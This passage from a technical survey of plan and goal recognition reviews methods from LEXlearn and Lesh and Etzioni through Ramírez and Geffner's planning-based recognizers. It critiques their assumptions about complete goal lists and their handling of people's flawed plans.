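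Cases from one person may not suit another. Fagan and Cunningham (2003) used case-based recognition to predict players' actions in the computer game Space Invaders. Their results suggested that a player's own past games gave the best predictions, but that another player's games also worked well. This may be because the game has so few possible moves.

### Learning a grammar of plans

In *Learning Combinatory Categorial Grammars for Plan Recognition*, Geib and Kantharaju (2018) wanted to learn the parsing rules for plan recognition that designers had previously written by hand. Their program, LEXlearn, takes successful action sequences, each paired with the goal it achieved. In their example, someone loads a package, drives to a location and unloads the package, and the goal is delivery.

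LEXlearn starts out knowing only the names of the actions and the objects they involve. It then considers what part driving might have played. Driving might complete something that loading began, or begin something that unloading completes. It might also be the center of a delivery, which the grammar writes as

drive → (deliver/{unload})\\{load},

meaning that a drive makes a delivery if a load comes before it and an unload comes after it. Counting the original possibility that driving is just driving, there are four candidates, and each gets a probability of 0.25. Further examples raise the probabilities of candidates that help to explain the labeled goals, and LEXlearn discards new candidates that fall below 0.0625.

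Without restrictions, LEXlearn could give an action one long rule for every sequence it had seen. Geib and Kantharaju point out that the grammar would then be a lookup table, so they limited each new rule to two other parts. This limit favors short sequences that many plans share. For example, LEXlearn learned that turning on a satellite's instrument and then turning the satellite is a unit that can appear in several plans. A grammar made of such units can accept combinations of them that nobody has recorded.

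The tests provide little evidence of how well it does so. To keep running times down, Geib and Kantharaju limited sequences in two of their five domains to six actions. This left them short of data, so they copied each sequence fifty times. The program had therefore probably seen most of the test plans in those domains during training. They also tested it with up to 25% of the actions missing. Missing actions are gaps in what the observer saw, whereas a person with a flawed plan takes actions that don't belong in any correct plan.

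The parser was also slow to recognize goals in the disaster-relief domain, where it settled on the right one only after 93.8% of the actions on average, compared with 56.8% for a planetary rover. These figures are inflated because the plans were short, but an assistant can't help much with a plan if it only recognizes it at the second-to-last step.

### Adapting to one person

Lesh (1997), in *Adaptive Goal Recognition*, argues that the same action can mean different things depending on who performs it. His example is a waitress at the College Inn Cafe who used to bring him scrambled eggs and rye toast without asking what he wanted. His program, Adapt, adjusts an existing recognizer to one person.

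Adapt doesn't need anyone to label that person's goals, because it treats a goal as a prediction about later commands. Suppose a recording contains fifteen commands, and after six of them the recognizer infers that the user wants to compress all her large files. Adapt counts this as correct if the remaining nine commands complete that goal. It scores the recognizer on a set of recordings, tries adding or removing each possible adjustment, keeps the best change, and repeats until no single change improves the score.

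Lesh tested Adapt on a recognizer that he and Oren Etzioni had designed, which builds candidate plans from descriptions of actions. The actor was a simulated cook called Toast, and Lesh inserted pointless actions into its behavior, such as putting butter in a pan. The original recognizer ruled out poached eggs when Toast used butter, even if Toast was poaching eggs. Adapt learned to disregard butter. Toast stopped as soon as the recognizer identified its goal, so fewer actions meant better recognition. When 29% of its actions were pointless, Toast took 21.4 actions per goal with the original recognizer and about 9 with the adapted one.

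However, scoring by results can penalize a correct recognizer when the person's plan is flawed. Suppose a user wants to delete her backup files, types the wrong commands and gives up. A recognizer that correctly inferred her goal is marked wrong because the files are still there. If this happens often, Adapt will favor recognizers that make no inferences about people like her.

Lesh found something similar in one of his own tests, when he cut off the second half of the plan in some training recordings, as if Toast had abandoned its goal. With 100 recordings the results were poor, so he used 400. The adapted recognizer identified the right goal 82% of the time when no plans were cut short, 74% when 15% were, and 63% when 20% were. It never identified a wrong goal, but it failed to identify any goal more often as more plans were cut short.

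### Completing plans that are not in the library

The work that most directly addressed missing plans borrowed a method from language processing. Tian, Zhuo and Kambhampati (2015), in *Discovering Underlying Plans Based on Distributed Representations of Actions*, treated each action as a word and each plan as a sentence. They used a model called Skip-gram, which represents every word as a list of numbers (a vector) and chooses the vectors so that each word predicts its neighbors as well as possible. For a library with T actions in all, it maximizes

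(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ log P(actionₜ₊ⱼ | actionₜ),

where j runs over the positions up to c places before or after action t. Actions that tend to appear in similar company end up with similar vectors. Their program, DUP, then looks for the set of missing actions that best fits the observed ones.

In their example, the library contains four plans for moving blocks, and an observer sees half of a fifth plan.

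| Step | Observed | DUP's completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up B | |
| 2 | | Stack B on A |
| 3 | Unstack D from C | |
| 4 | Put down D | |
| 5 | | Pick up C |
| 6 | Stack C on B | |
| 7 | | Pick up D |
| 8 | | Stack D on C |

The completed plan isn't in the library, but it successfully builds a tower with A at the bottom and D at the top. It differs from one of the four stored plans only by extra steps in the middle that move D out of the way.

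In *Discovering Underlying Plans Based on Shallow Models*, Zhuo, Zha and Kambhampati (2018) extended the tests and added a second program, RNNPlanner, which uses a neural network that retains information about earlier actions. They ran a planner on random problems to produce 5,000 plans in each of three domains, then hid some actions in the test plans. DUP was generally more accurate than a program that matched observations to the library. It also generally outperformed a program that learned descriptions of actions from the same plans, even though that program also had information about starting states and possible goals. DUP's accuracy held up when a quarter of the actions were missing.

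A prediction counted as accurate if the right action was among up to ten suggestions. The programs were also given the number and location of the missing actions. When only a quarter of the actions were missing, most gaps had visible actions on both sides. When more than three consecutive actions were missing from the middle of a plan, and the programs used only one action on each side, the accuracy of both fell below 20%. Random guessing would do far worse, since ten guesses cover less than 1% of the 1,250 actions in the blocks domain.

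Instead of assuming that the library contains the actor's plan, these programs assume that it contains every action. If nobody in the recordings used a bow, the bow has no vector, and the program can't recognize that it resembles a gun. Zhuo and colleagues also assumed that all observed actions were correct, which leaves out flawed plans. They hoped that a later version might criticize a person's plan, but a program that has learned only which actions occur together could easily criticize a plan just because it is unusual.

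### The same recognizer on people and on a planner

Most of the tests so far used plans generated by programs. In 2005, Blaylock and Allen reported how one recognizer performed on both human and artificial behavior.

The human data consisted of commands that Linux users at the University of Rochester typed to carry out a task given in plain English, such as finding a file with a certain name. The artificial data, called the Monroe corpus, dealt with emergencies such as riots and broken power lines. A planner generated it by choosing goals and starting conditions at random and then assembling plans from a library. The planner produced 5,000 sessions in less than ten minutes.

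The recognizer learned from labeled sessions how common each goal was and which commands tended to follow which. It then scored each goal by multiplying

P(goal) × P(action 2 | action 1, goal) × P(action 3 | action 2, goal) × …

and made a guess if the best goal's probability was high enough.

| | Linux users | Monroe planner |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 457 | 5,000 |
| Possible goals | 19 | 10 |
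| Average actions per session | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| First guesses that were correct | 37.6% | 95.6% |
| Pairs of guesses that included the goal | 64.1% | 99.4% |
| Sessions that ended with the right first guess | 37.4% | 96.4% |

Besides one coming from people and the other from a planner, the two sets of data differ in ways that could explain part of the gap between 37.6% and 95.6%. Blaylock and Allen pointed out that Monroe had far more training data and fewer goals. The recognizer trained on about 450 sessions per goal for Monroe, while the whole Linux corpus had about 24 per goal. Linux commands also fit plan notation badly. For example, "ls" lists files and adding "-l" also shows their sizes, so a description that treats every "ls" as the same action loses that difference.

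The choice of goals also affected the results. *Statistical Goal Parameter Recognition*, an earlier paper by Blaylock and Allen on the Linux data, noted that the recognizer often confused finding a file by its name with finding one by its extension. It also mistook steps for goals, since a user who wants to move files has to find them first. These errors probably explain much of the improvement when the recognizer could make two guesses.

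Blaylock and Allen also tuned the probability required for a guess separately for each corpus, setting it at 0.7 for Monroe and 0.4 for Linux. A higher threshold tends to make guesses more accurate, but it should also leave more sessions without one. Since 96.4% of the Monroe sessions still ended with a correct guess, I doubt the threshold explains much of the gap.

The same plan library produced both the training and the test sessions for Monroe, so the completeness assumption was true by construction. The Linux users also mistyped and misunderstood commands, which the Monroe planner never did.

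### The user who tried grep

One of those users had to find a file with a certain name and tried several times with "grep", which searches for text inside files, when the right command was probably "find". For the rest of the session, the recognizer kept predicting that the user was looking for text in a file. Blaylock and Allen said that mistakes of this kind often ruined an entire session.

The user's goal was one of the nineteen, but the plan was flawed, in Pollack's sense, because it rested on a false belief about what grep does. Repeating the command made the recognizer surer of the wrong goal, just as a second morning of watching made the observer surer that the bank guard was a robber. A colleague beside the user would have noticed that the command kept failing to help, but the formula uses only the commands the user typed, not their output.

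More recordings could fix this particular case. If many people confuse grep with find, their sessions will appear in the training data labeled with the right goal, and the recognizer will learn that someone using grep is sometimes looking for a file. Nobody would have to write this error into a bug library. But the recognizer wouldn't learn that using grep here is a mistake, so it couldn't tell the user what was wrong.

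The way Blaylock and Allen prepared the data limits even this kind of learning. They removed every session whose user reported failure, along with mistyped commands and many commands that produced errors. They kept the grep user's session, but would have removed that of someone who tried grep, never thought of find and gave up. Users who can't achieve their goals alone matter most for a help system. Blaylock and Allen recognized that failed sessions might help a recognizer identify those goals, but left that for future work.

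### What recordings cannot supply

Recordings can supply plans that no designer thought of, including the guard's, and show how common each one is. They can also provide a prior for the "none of the above" hypothesis, though its likelihood remains as hard to set as before. Good–Turing, a standard statistical estimate, puts the chance that the next plan will be new at roughly the share of recordings whose plan occurs exactly once. If 30 of 1,000 recorded visits to the bank each follow a plan that no other visit follows, the estimate is 3%.

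A learned library also gives no indication of which plans it lacks. Pereira observes that models learned from data tend to be imperfect, while most recognizers assume that their model is complete and correct. The experimenters supplied the nineteen goals in Blaylock and Allen's recognizer and told each user what to do. If a user had checked her email halfway through, the recognizer would have had to attribute that to one of the nineteen goals.

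More recent systems, such as GRAIL, learn more but keep this limit. *Robust Neurosymbolic Goal and Plan Recognition*, from 2023, combines planning methods with a learned model of which state is likely to come next. The system can fill in states that the observer missed and disregard observations that look faulty. This is useful when a sensor fails, but when the person has done something unusual, the system may discard the odd observation, which may be the most informative one.

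Test data also remains a problem. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, from 2026, generates several plans for the same goal to make artificial tests less dependent on the biases of one planner. This adds variety only among plans that work, so to learn about flawed plans, researchers would have to keep the failed sessions and ask the people involved what they had been trying to do.

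## Recognizing goals from action descriptions without stored plans

A program that learns plans from recordings of people following them won't recognize a new plan, such as that of the first person to hunt with a bow. A program given a description of what bows do could recognize it, but chaining actions together, as James Allen's program did, soon produces too many chains to search. Lesh and Etzioni's program, described in *A Sound and Fast Goal Recognizer* (1995), avoids building chains by starting with every listed goal and removing those that the observed actions can't be serving.

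It takes four inputs:

- the actions observed so far
- some of the actor's beliefs, or none if the observer doesn't know any
- action schemas, which are templates for kinds of action, with their preconditions and effects
- goal schemas, which are templates for goals, such as finding a file with some name

The output is the list of goals that remain. Kautz's recognizer also needed stored plans that connect actions with goals. Lesh and Etzioni replaced these with a general definition of a plan. By their count, a library for n kinds of action could need up to 2ⁿ entries for complex actions, or about four million for the 22 kinds in their tests. But without the library, they could no longer put arbitrary constraints between steps, such as requiring one to follow another within an hour.

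### What counts as a plan for a goal

A goal is consistent with the observed actions if there is at least one plan for it that meets four conditions:

1. Carrying out the plan could begin with exactly the actions observed so far.
2. Every action in the plan is an instance of one of the action schemas.
3. The plan would achieve the goal in at least one situation that fits the beliefs the program was given.
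4. Every action in the plan supports a later action or the goal itself.

An action supports a later one if it brings about something the later one requires and nothing in between undoes it. Getting a gun supports shooting a deer, unless the hunter leaves the gun on the train.

The fourth condition is the relevance assumption. Without it, no action could count against any goal, because a person might do things unrelated to what she wanted.

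The relevance assumption does not require people to be efficient. The quickest way to find out how much space a Unix directory uses is the "du" command, but someone could instead list the files with their sizes and add up the numbers. Lesh and Etzioni wanted their program to allow for this.

### Removing links until nothing changes

The program builds a graph with a node for each observed action, each kind of action the person might still take, and each goal. At first, every node has a link to every node, including itself. A link means that one action may support another action or a goal. The program then applies rules that remove links and nodes, including these seven:

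| Rule | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Matching | A link from X to Y, if X brings about nothing that Y requires |
| Order | A link from an observed action to itself or to an earlier one |
| Prefix | A link from a future action to an observed one |
| Clobber | A link between two observed actions, if one in between undid the relevant effect |
| Goal connection | A goal, if some observed action has no path of links to it |
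| Impossible conjunct | A goal, if the actor believes part of it is false and no remaining action could make it true |
| Obsolete | A kind of future action with no path of links to any remaining goal |

Removing one item can make another removable, so the program repeats the rules until a pass changes nothing.

In one of Lesh and Etzioni's examples, a user types "cd /papers", which moves her to the directory papers, and then "grep motivating paper.tex", which searches the file paper.tex for the word "motivating". The program considers three goals: finding a file named paper.tex, finding a file with that name that contains "motivating", and finding a free printer. It includes four kinds of action, which are "cd", "grep", "ls" (listing files) and "lpq" (checking a printer's queue). The three goals, the four kinds of action and the two commands she typed make a graph of nine nodes and 81 links.

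In the first pass, the matching rule removes 61 links. For example, it removes the link from "grep" to the printer goal because searching inside a file reveals nothing about printers. The order and prefix rules remove five more. In the second pass, the program looks for paths from both of the user's commands to each goal. "Grep" has no path to finding a file by name alone, and neither command has a path to finding a printer, so the program removes both goals. In the third pass, the program removes "lpq", which was useful only for the printer goal. The fourth pass changes nothing, and the program reports that the user is looking for a file named paper.tex that contains "motivating".

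The graph stays small because it stores links between pairs of nodes rather than whole plans. With 249 goals, 22 kinds of action and 16 observed actions, it starts with 82,369 links. This number does not depend on the length of the person's plan, because a plan can use the same nodes more than once, as when a man goes home and sets out again. Lesh and Etzioni proved that the running time is polynomial. Their upper bound, which they described as loose, grows with the sixth power of the number of nodes.

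### Sound but incomplete

A goal recognizer is sound if it never discards a consistent goal, and complete if it discards every inconsistent one. Lesh and Etzioni's program is sound because its graph starts with every possible link, and each rule removes only what no consistent plan could contain.

The method is incomplete because its rules don't check whether a whole plan would work. Suppose a goal is to have a file that is both compressed and readable as plain text. Compressing the file supports the first half and decompressing it supports the second, so the seven rules above would keep the goal, although no plan can achieve both halves at once. To catch every such case, a program would have to search through whole plans, which takes time exponential in the length of the longest plan. If the number of possible situations is unlimited, the search may never end.

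Soundness guarantees only that the recognizer won't discard a goal that is consistent under the four conditions. If a person's behavior violates one of these conditions, a sound recognizer can discard her actual goal.

### Tests on Unix users

Lesh and Etzioni gave students in their department tasks described in English and recorded the Unix commands the students typed, removing apparent typing errors. The program received no information about the students' beliefs. The 249 goals consisted of 129 kinds of file search, 15 other goals, and the 105 pairs of those 15. The program took an average of 1.4 seconds to process each command.

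| Task | Average number of commands | Goals left out of 249 | What the remaining goals share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a file named "core" | 2.25 | 155 | Nothing |
| Find a file that contains "motivating" and whose name ends in ".tex" | 16 | 37 | Finding a file that contains some word |
| Find a machine with a low load, and see whether Oren Etzioni is logged in to another one | 3 | 1 | The whole goal |
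| Compress all large files in a directory and its subdirectories | 20.5 | 15 | Compressing the large files |

In these tests, the program caught every inconsistency between the goals and the commands, but it narrowed the list to a single goal in only one of the four tasks. The students looking for "core" just moved between directories and listed files until they saw it, and those commands help with almost any goal that involves files. All 155 remaining goals were consistent with what the students did, so a better algorithm would not have ruled out more of them. Lesh and Etzioni concluded that a person's actions in Unix are unlikely to single out one goal, even when the list of goals is fairly short.

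As a partial remedy, they reported what all the remaining goals had in common. In the fourth task, the 15 remaining goals were to compress the large files, either alone or along with one of 14 other goals, so an assistant could have offered to compress them without knowing whether the student also wanted a printer. In the search for "motivating", the common part emerged after four commands on average, 12 commands before the students finished.

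This works only if the person's goal is on the list. Suppose a user wants to compress a few large files to send to a colleague, but every listed goal that fits her actions includes compressing all the large files. The assistant would then offer to compress files she wants to leave alone.

### Three remaining assumptions

The relevance assumption fails whenever someone does something pointless. Lesh and Etzioni give the examples of people who return to their home directory out of habit or stop to mop their brow. If an action has no path to the person's real goal, the program discards that goal and never brings it back. Lesh later describes a version with "background goals", such as having cash, so that a stop at a cash machine need not count as a step towards the person's other goals. But he notes that a program with every possible background goal would never identify any goal.

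The program also assumes that the actor and the observer both correctly understand what actions do. For the Linux user who tried to find a file by name using "grep", the program would discard the real goal at the first "grep", just as it discarded the goal of finding paper.tex by name. Blaylock and Allen's recognizer never reduced a goal's probability to zero, so later commands could in principle have corrected its mistake.

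Lesh and Etzioni acknowledged that, unlike Pollack's system, theirs could not recognize plans based on a wrong model of an action. Their system does allow for an actor's mistakes about the situation. If the observer doesn't know where Pollack thinks Kathy is, Pollack's call to the hospital is consistent with wanting to talk to Kathy, because the call would work if Kathy were there. The program keeps the right goal but doesn't point out the mistake.

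Finally, the program assumes that the actor's goal is on the list. If the listed goals are hunting, robbery and cashing a check, and the bank guard gets his gun and goes to the bank, the program concludes that he plans a robbery. The gun doesn't help him cash a check and being at the bank doesn't help him hunt, but robbery requires both. Kautz's observer reached the same conclusion, but this program does so without a stored plan for robbery.

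If robbery weren't on the list, the program would discard every goal, which would at least be a sign that something was missing. But to handle people with several goals, Lesh and Etzioni proposed that the program then try all pairs of goals, followed by all triples, so it would find that the guard is hunting and cashing a check.

### When a better description makes recognition worse

When the user typed "cd /papers", the program ruled out the goal of finding a free printer. Lesh and Etzioni pointed out that this could be a mistake, because one of the papers might contain a list of printers. They didn't mind missing such an obscure plan, but it bothered them that the program could reject it only because its description of the world was poor. They wrote that in a complete description, most actions can contribute to most goals. The goal connection rule would then remove very little, and they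 expected to need a stronger constraint than relevance.

Their program therefore relies on its designer to leave things out. If the description of a watch lists everything a watch could be good for, asking for one will fit almost any goal. But a missing effect has much the same result as a missing plan in a library. If the description doesn't mention that a watch contains parts, the program will never infer why MacGyver wants one. The designer can write such descriptions more quickly than a plan library, since one description of a bow serves every plan that uses a bow. But omissions are harder to see in them, because no list shows which plans are excluded.

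An observer with a full description would need a way to tell a plausible plan from one that is merely possible. Kautz's theory also had no way to do this, and in his doctoral thesis Blaylock (2005) calls this a general weakness of logic-based recognizers. Lesh and Etzioni suggested assigning probabilities to the remaining goals as a possible next step, and planner-based recognizers later ranked goals by the cost of reaching them.

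### Hundreds of thousands of goals

The 1995 program checked each goal on the list, which becomes slow when goals are combinations of properties. For example, a person might be looking for a file that is large, old, or both. Each additional property doubles the number of combinations, so seventeen properties give 131,072, including the search with no conditions.

In *Scaling Up Goal Recognition*, Lesh and Etzioni (1996) addressed this with version spaces, a method from machine learning. The program stores only the most specific and the least specific goals that are still consistent. These two boundaries represent everything between them, so the program doesn't have to list every possible goal. Lesh and Etzioni had already identified a class of goals for which checking n goals is enough to determine which of 2ⁿ goals are consistent, so 17 checks could cover 131,072 goals.

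Blaylock calls a goal decomposable if each added condition makes it more specific. The typical case is searching for something with a set of features. He explains that the program's running time for decomposable goals grows only with the logarithm of their number, and it ran quickly even with hundreds of thousands of them. He thought it probably unbeatable for such goals. He noted that many domains also include other goals, and for those the program is no faster than its predecessor.

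The large number of goals also makes the list look more complete than it is. All 131,072 come from 17 properties that a designer chose, so the list omits the goal of anyone looking for a file by a different property.

Lesh later simulated people looking for a computer with certain properties while the program suggested machines to them. If the program's set of properties left out memory size, it could suggest a machine with a small memory after someone had checked five with large memories. Including more of the 15 possible properties reduced the number of wrong suggestions, but people had to search longer before the program suggested a machine they could use. This delay was consistent with Lesh and Etzioni's expectation that a fuller description of actions would weaken pruning.

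### Inferring goals from what people achieve

Hong (2001), in *Goal Recognition through Goal Graph Analysis*, reduced the ambiguity by considering only goals the actor has already at least partly achieved. Like Lesh and Etzioni's program, his needs descriptions of actions and goals, but it also needs a description of the world before the first action. After each action, it identifies what has changed and lists every goal that is now wholly or partly achieved. It then traces which actions contributed to each goal, either directly or by making another contributing action possible. If more than half of the actions contributed to a goal, the program counts that goal as consistent.

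In Hong's example, a briefcase is at the office and a dictionary is at home. Someone takes the briefcase home, puts the dictionary in it and carries it back to the office. Two of these actions contributed to having the dictionary in the briefcase, but all three contributed to moving the dictionary to the office. The program ranks the second goal higher because more actions contributed to it. If the person then takes the dictionary out, the program switches to the goal of keeping the dictionary at the office, because the last action contributed to that goal and not to the move.

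The majority rule weakens the relevance assumption. A user can return to her home directory out of habit, and the program will still recognize her goal if enough of her other commands contributed to it.

Hong tested the program on 14 tasks from the same collection of Unix data, with 35 kinds of action and 249 goal schemas. He required more than two-thirds of the commands to contribute. The program's final list included the assigned goal in 13 of the 14 tasks, and in seven of those it was the only goal. On the four tasks in the table above, the program ended with 4, 1, 2 and 1 goals, compared with Lesh and Etzioni's 155, 37, 1 and 15.

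These figures make the improvement look larger than it was. Hong's program had information about which files existed and what was in them, but Lesh and Etzioni's had none about the starting situation. In addition, Lesh and Etzioni counted kinds of goal, such as finding a file with some name, whereas Hong counted particular goals, such as finding the file named "core". In that task, his program kept four goals because the student's "ls" command had listed four files, and nothing showed which one the student wanted. Hong thought a human observer could not have done better.

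Hong's program also identifies goals later than Lesh and Etzioni's, which could often report a common part well before the person finished. Hong's cannot recognize a goal until the person has achieved at least some of it. Blaylock judged it suitable only for analysis after the fact. Hong intended it for explaining past actions, for example in a system that reviews what a user did and suggests a quicker method.

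Waiting for results keeps the program from classifying the bank guard as a robber if the goal of robbery is to have the bank's money, because the guard has achieved none of that goal. However, the program also won't identify a real robber until he has the money.

The task the program missed was finding a printer that was out of paper. The student's commands didn't find one, so the program had no result from which to infer the goal. A flawed plan can also have an effect the person didn't want. If a user means to move a file but deletes it by mistake, Hong's program will infer that she wanted to delete it.

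People sometimes complete a goal mentally, without entering a command. In one task, students had to find a file with fewer than 20 words. From one student's commands, Hong's program identified the goal as finding a file called index.tex and learning its word count. It couldn't identify the more specific goal because the student saw that the count was below 20 without using a command to compare the numbers.

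The average time per command was about 3.6 seconds. Hong then changed the files and directories in one task, keeping the same 249 goal schemas, to increase the number of possible goals from about 10,000 to about 100,000. The time per command grew roughly in proportion. As with Lesh and Etzioni's combinations of properties, the change added many goals of the kinds already listed, but no new kinds.

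Even among listed goals, the program sometimes couldn't make a choice that people would find easy. In one task, a student ran a compression utility on every file in a directory called "backups". The program ended with six possible goals. One was to process all of the files, and each of the other five was to find a particular file with the resulting properties. Hong pointed out that people were unlikely to process an entire directory just to find one file, but his program couldn't use that fact to choose.

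## What recognizers built on planners still assume

Hong's program might have chosen better if it had considered the cost of the actions, since a student who wanted one compressed file could have compressed that file alone. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) built a recognizer around this idea. It needs an action model, the starting situation, a list of possible goals and the observed actions. For each goal, a planner finds the cost of the lowest-cost plan, then the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions in the order they occurred. If the two costs are equal, the actor could be pursuing that goal without wasting effort, so the recognizer keeps the goal. Otherwise, it discards it.

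An ordinary planner cannot take account of what someone has already done, so Ramírez and Geffner turned the observations into extra goals. If the observer saw a man take his bow and then drive to the woods, the planner has to find a plan that gets him a deer and also makes two invented facts true, "took the bow" and "then drove to the woods". Only the observed actions, in that order, can make them true.

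In one example, someone is stacking lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray", each of which takes at least 14 moves. The observer sees the person take T off A, take R off E, and pick up T. Only "tray" has a 14-move plan that includes all three moves, so it is the only goal left. In tests with about 20 possible words, an average of 10.3 words remained when the observer saw a tenth of the actions, 3.7 when it saw 30%, and 1.2 when it saw all of them. The exact method took 20 minutes or more per problem. An approximation that did no searching took less than half a second, and its answers overlapped with the exact ones by 74% to 94%.

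### Turning wasted effort into a probability

The 2009 recognizer drops a goal as soon as the actor takes one unnecessary step. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, gave the example of a walker who wanders a little on the way to one of six destinations. The earlier method would have ruled out all six. They replaced its yes-or-no test with a likelihood:

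P(O | G) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β × Δ)), where Δ = cost(G, with O) − cost(G, without O).

Here G is the goal and O the observed actions. The first cost is the lowest cost of any plan for G that includes all the observed actions, and the second is the lowest cost of any plan for G that doesn't. The positive scale β sets how heavily wasted effort counts against a goal. If the two costs are equal, Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. If every plan for the goal includes the observed actions, the likelihood is 1. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the goals' priors.

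The formula assumes that people are less likely to follow a plan the more it costs, with the probability proportional to exp(−β × cost). It also approximates all the plans of each kind by the lowest-cost one. Ramírez and Geffner point out that this approximation can distort the result. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one of them includes the observed actions, the formula gives a likelihood of 0.5, although 0.25 would be more accurate.

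The planner needs no modification and solves two problems for each goal, so 20 goals take 40 runs. Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains. When the observer saw at least 30% of the actions and the planner found optimal plans, the true goal was among the top-ranked goals in at least 93% of the problems in every domain. A quick planner that stopped at the first plan it found did much worse with the lettered blocks, where the true word ranked at the top only 73% of the time even when all the actions were observed.

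The method handles some novel plans well. Suppose hunting with a bow has the same cost as hunting with a gun, and β is 1. When the man takes his bow, hunting gets a likelihood of 0.5. If he were going to cash a check, taking the bow would be a wasted step with a cost of 1, so that goal gets a likelihood of about 0.27. With equal priors, the observer is 65% sure that he is going hunting, even though nobody has stored a plan that uses a bow.

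### The woman who thought the door was locked

Suppose a woman in an office building wants to go to the mail room. The shortest route is through a door and has a cost of 7. The door is open, but she thinks it is locked, so she walks through the courtyard at a cost of 10. The observer's list of possible goals also includes the archive, which has a cost of 10 through the courtyard and 12 by any other route. The scale is 1 and the two goals have equal priors.

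| | Mail room (her goal) | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan through the courtyard | 10 | 10 |
| Cheapest plan by another route | 7 | 12 |
| Cost difference | 3 | −2 |
| Likelihood | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Probability | 5% | 95% |

The observer is about 95% sure that she is going to the archive. Priors would correct this only if people went to the mail room at least 19 times as often as to the archive. Lowering the scale to 0.1 would reduce the observer's confidence to 56%, but it would also reduce confidence in correct conclusions, and the observer would still rank the archive first.

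A better planner wouldn't help either, because the costs in the table are correct for the actual building but not for the building as she believes it to be. If the door were locked and the next-best route to the mail room cost 12, her real goal would also get a likelihood of 0.88, and the observer would rate the two destinations as equally likely. To reach that result, the observer would have to attribute to her a belief it knows is false, as Pollack's expert did with the man who wanted to protect his mail file.

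Ramírez and Geffner had excluded such cases by assuming that the actor and the observer both have complete information about the starting situation. More generally, their method assumes that the list of possible goals includes the actor's goal, that the actor and observer share an action model, and that the actor's behavior is close to optimal.

### How these assumptions became standard

Masters and Vered identified 20 assumptions in work on model-based goal recognition, which uses a model of the domain rather than stored plans. By default, the actor and the observer are assumed to share exactly the same model. This simplifies recognition because the observer can consider what its own goal would be if it were taking the same actions. However, the observer then usually judges the actor's efficiency by its own costs. Someone who avoids the stairs because of a bad knee can therefore seem irrational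 to an observer that counts only distance.

Masters and Vered also found that researchers used "noise" for two different problems. It could mean that a sensor reported something that never happened, or that the actor really did something inefficient. They warned that researchers could deal with one of these problems and think they had dealt with both.

The assumption that the actor's goal is on the list isn't one of the 20. Masters and Vered's table comparing dozens of papers has a column for actors with a different model but none for unlisted goals. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that its definition of the task "bakes" the assumption in. Under that definition, the observations come from a plan for one of the candidate goals, so a test that follows it can't measure what happens when the actor's goal isn't on the list.

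Suppose the observer of the bank guard has a list containing hunting, robbery and cashing a check, and each unnecessary action costs 1. Robbing a bank requires both getting a gun and going to the bank, so robbery has a likelihood of 1. Hunting and cashing a check each make one of those actions unnecessary, so each has a likelihood of 0.27. With equal priors, the observer is 65% sure that the guard is a robber. This is an improvement on Kautz's observer, who had no doubt, but the three goals still share all of the probability, leaving none for goals outside the list.

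An action model can also inherit the gaps in a plan library. For their test on computer intrusions, Ramírez and Geffner converted a library of attacks into an action model by having each step supply something that the next one required. If the library has no attack that uses a stolen password, the model won't allow one either. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016; written in 2009) proved that a planner can do library-based recognition in general. Its conversion gives every action a cost of zero, so that the planner accepts any plan in the library, however inefficient. In a test with plans for simulated soccer, the planner found a plan in which a player runs forward and kicks, but none in which the player runs forward, turns to another player and then kicks, because the library didn't contain one. A planner can therefore construct new plans only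 if someone has described the actions independently of the plans they usually belong to.

### Recognition without a list of goals

David Pattison and Derek Long developed a planning-based approach at about the same time as Ramírez and Geffner, and theirs needed no list of goals. *A New Heuristic-Based Model of Goal Recognition Without Libraries* (Pattison 2015) describes IGRAPH, a program that uses the action model to work out which facts the actor could bring about and treats these as possible goals.

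The woman who takes her grandmother's ring to the bank wants to put it in a safe-deposit box. If the action model describes what safe-deposit boxes do, "the ring is in the box" is a fact she could make true, so the program can consider it as a possible goal even though nobody listed it. As she acts, the program estimates how much work remains to make each fact true, and the facts she is getting closer to become more probable as goals.

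A person may want several facts to be true together, and 20 facts can be combined in more than a million ways. Pattison therefore had the program assess each fact separately and then combine the likely ones into a guess about what the person wants. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it can miss connections between facts, as when someone wants the ring and its certificate in the same box but doesn't mind which box.

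Without a list of goals to choose from, a program can also make a guess that is partly right. Pattison scored each guess on precision, the share of the predicted facts that were in the true goal, and recall, the share of the true goal's facts that the program had predicted. He took his test problems from international planning competitions, where the actors were planning programs. So although the tests had no list of goals, their actors were still right about what their actions would do.

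The program also has more ways to be wrong than one with a short list of goals, because most effects of people's actions aren't their goals. When the woman walks into the bank, she gets closer to doing everything that anyone can do there, and she also ends up indoors. Pattison used an analysis of the domain to give some facts higher prior probabilities as goals than others. But the program can still recognize only goals that its model can describe. If the model describes only where things are, the program can't recognize that someone is walking for exercise.

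### Action models with gaps

An observer may not know everything an action requires or does. Pereira, Felipe Meneguzzi and others let the designer mark preconditions and effects as possible rather than known. For example, a designer who isn't sure that a bow can kill a deer can list "armed" as a possible effect of taking a bow. Each possible entry may be true or false, so ten of them allow 1,024 complete models.

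Calling a planner for every goal in each of these models would be slow. Pereira instead used landmarks, facts that must become true at some point in any plan for a goal. Being armed and being in the woods are landmarks for hunting. The recognizer estimates how far the actor has progressed through each goal's landmarks, and one of its two versions gives more weight to landmarks that few goals share. Pereira extended both versions to landmarks that depend on possible preconditions and effects, so taking a bow could count towards hunting.

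To test this, he removed information from complete action models and replaced it with possible preconditions and effects. The extended methods were fast, and accurate at most levels of incompleteness when he compared them with the original versions. In separate experiments, he trained neural networks to learn approximate models of continuous movement from past observations, then used these models to recognize goals.

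These results show that a recognizer can work without a complete action model, which helps with novel plans. But a designer has to suspect that an effect exists before marking it as possible. Also, only the observer's knowledge had gaps. The actions in the tests came from plans made with the complete models, so nobody in them acted on a false belief, unlike the woman in the office building.

### When wasted steps make the observer more confident

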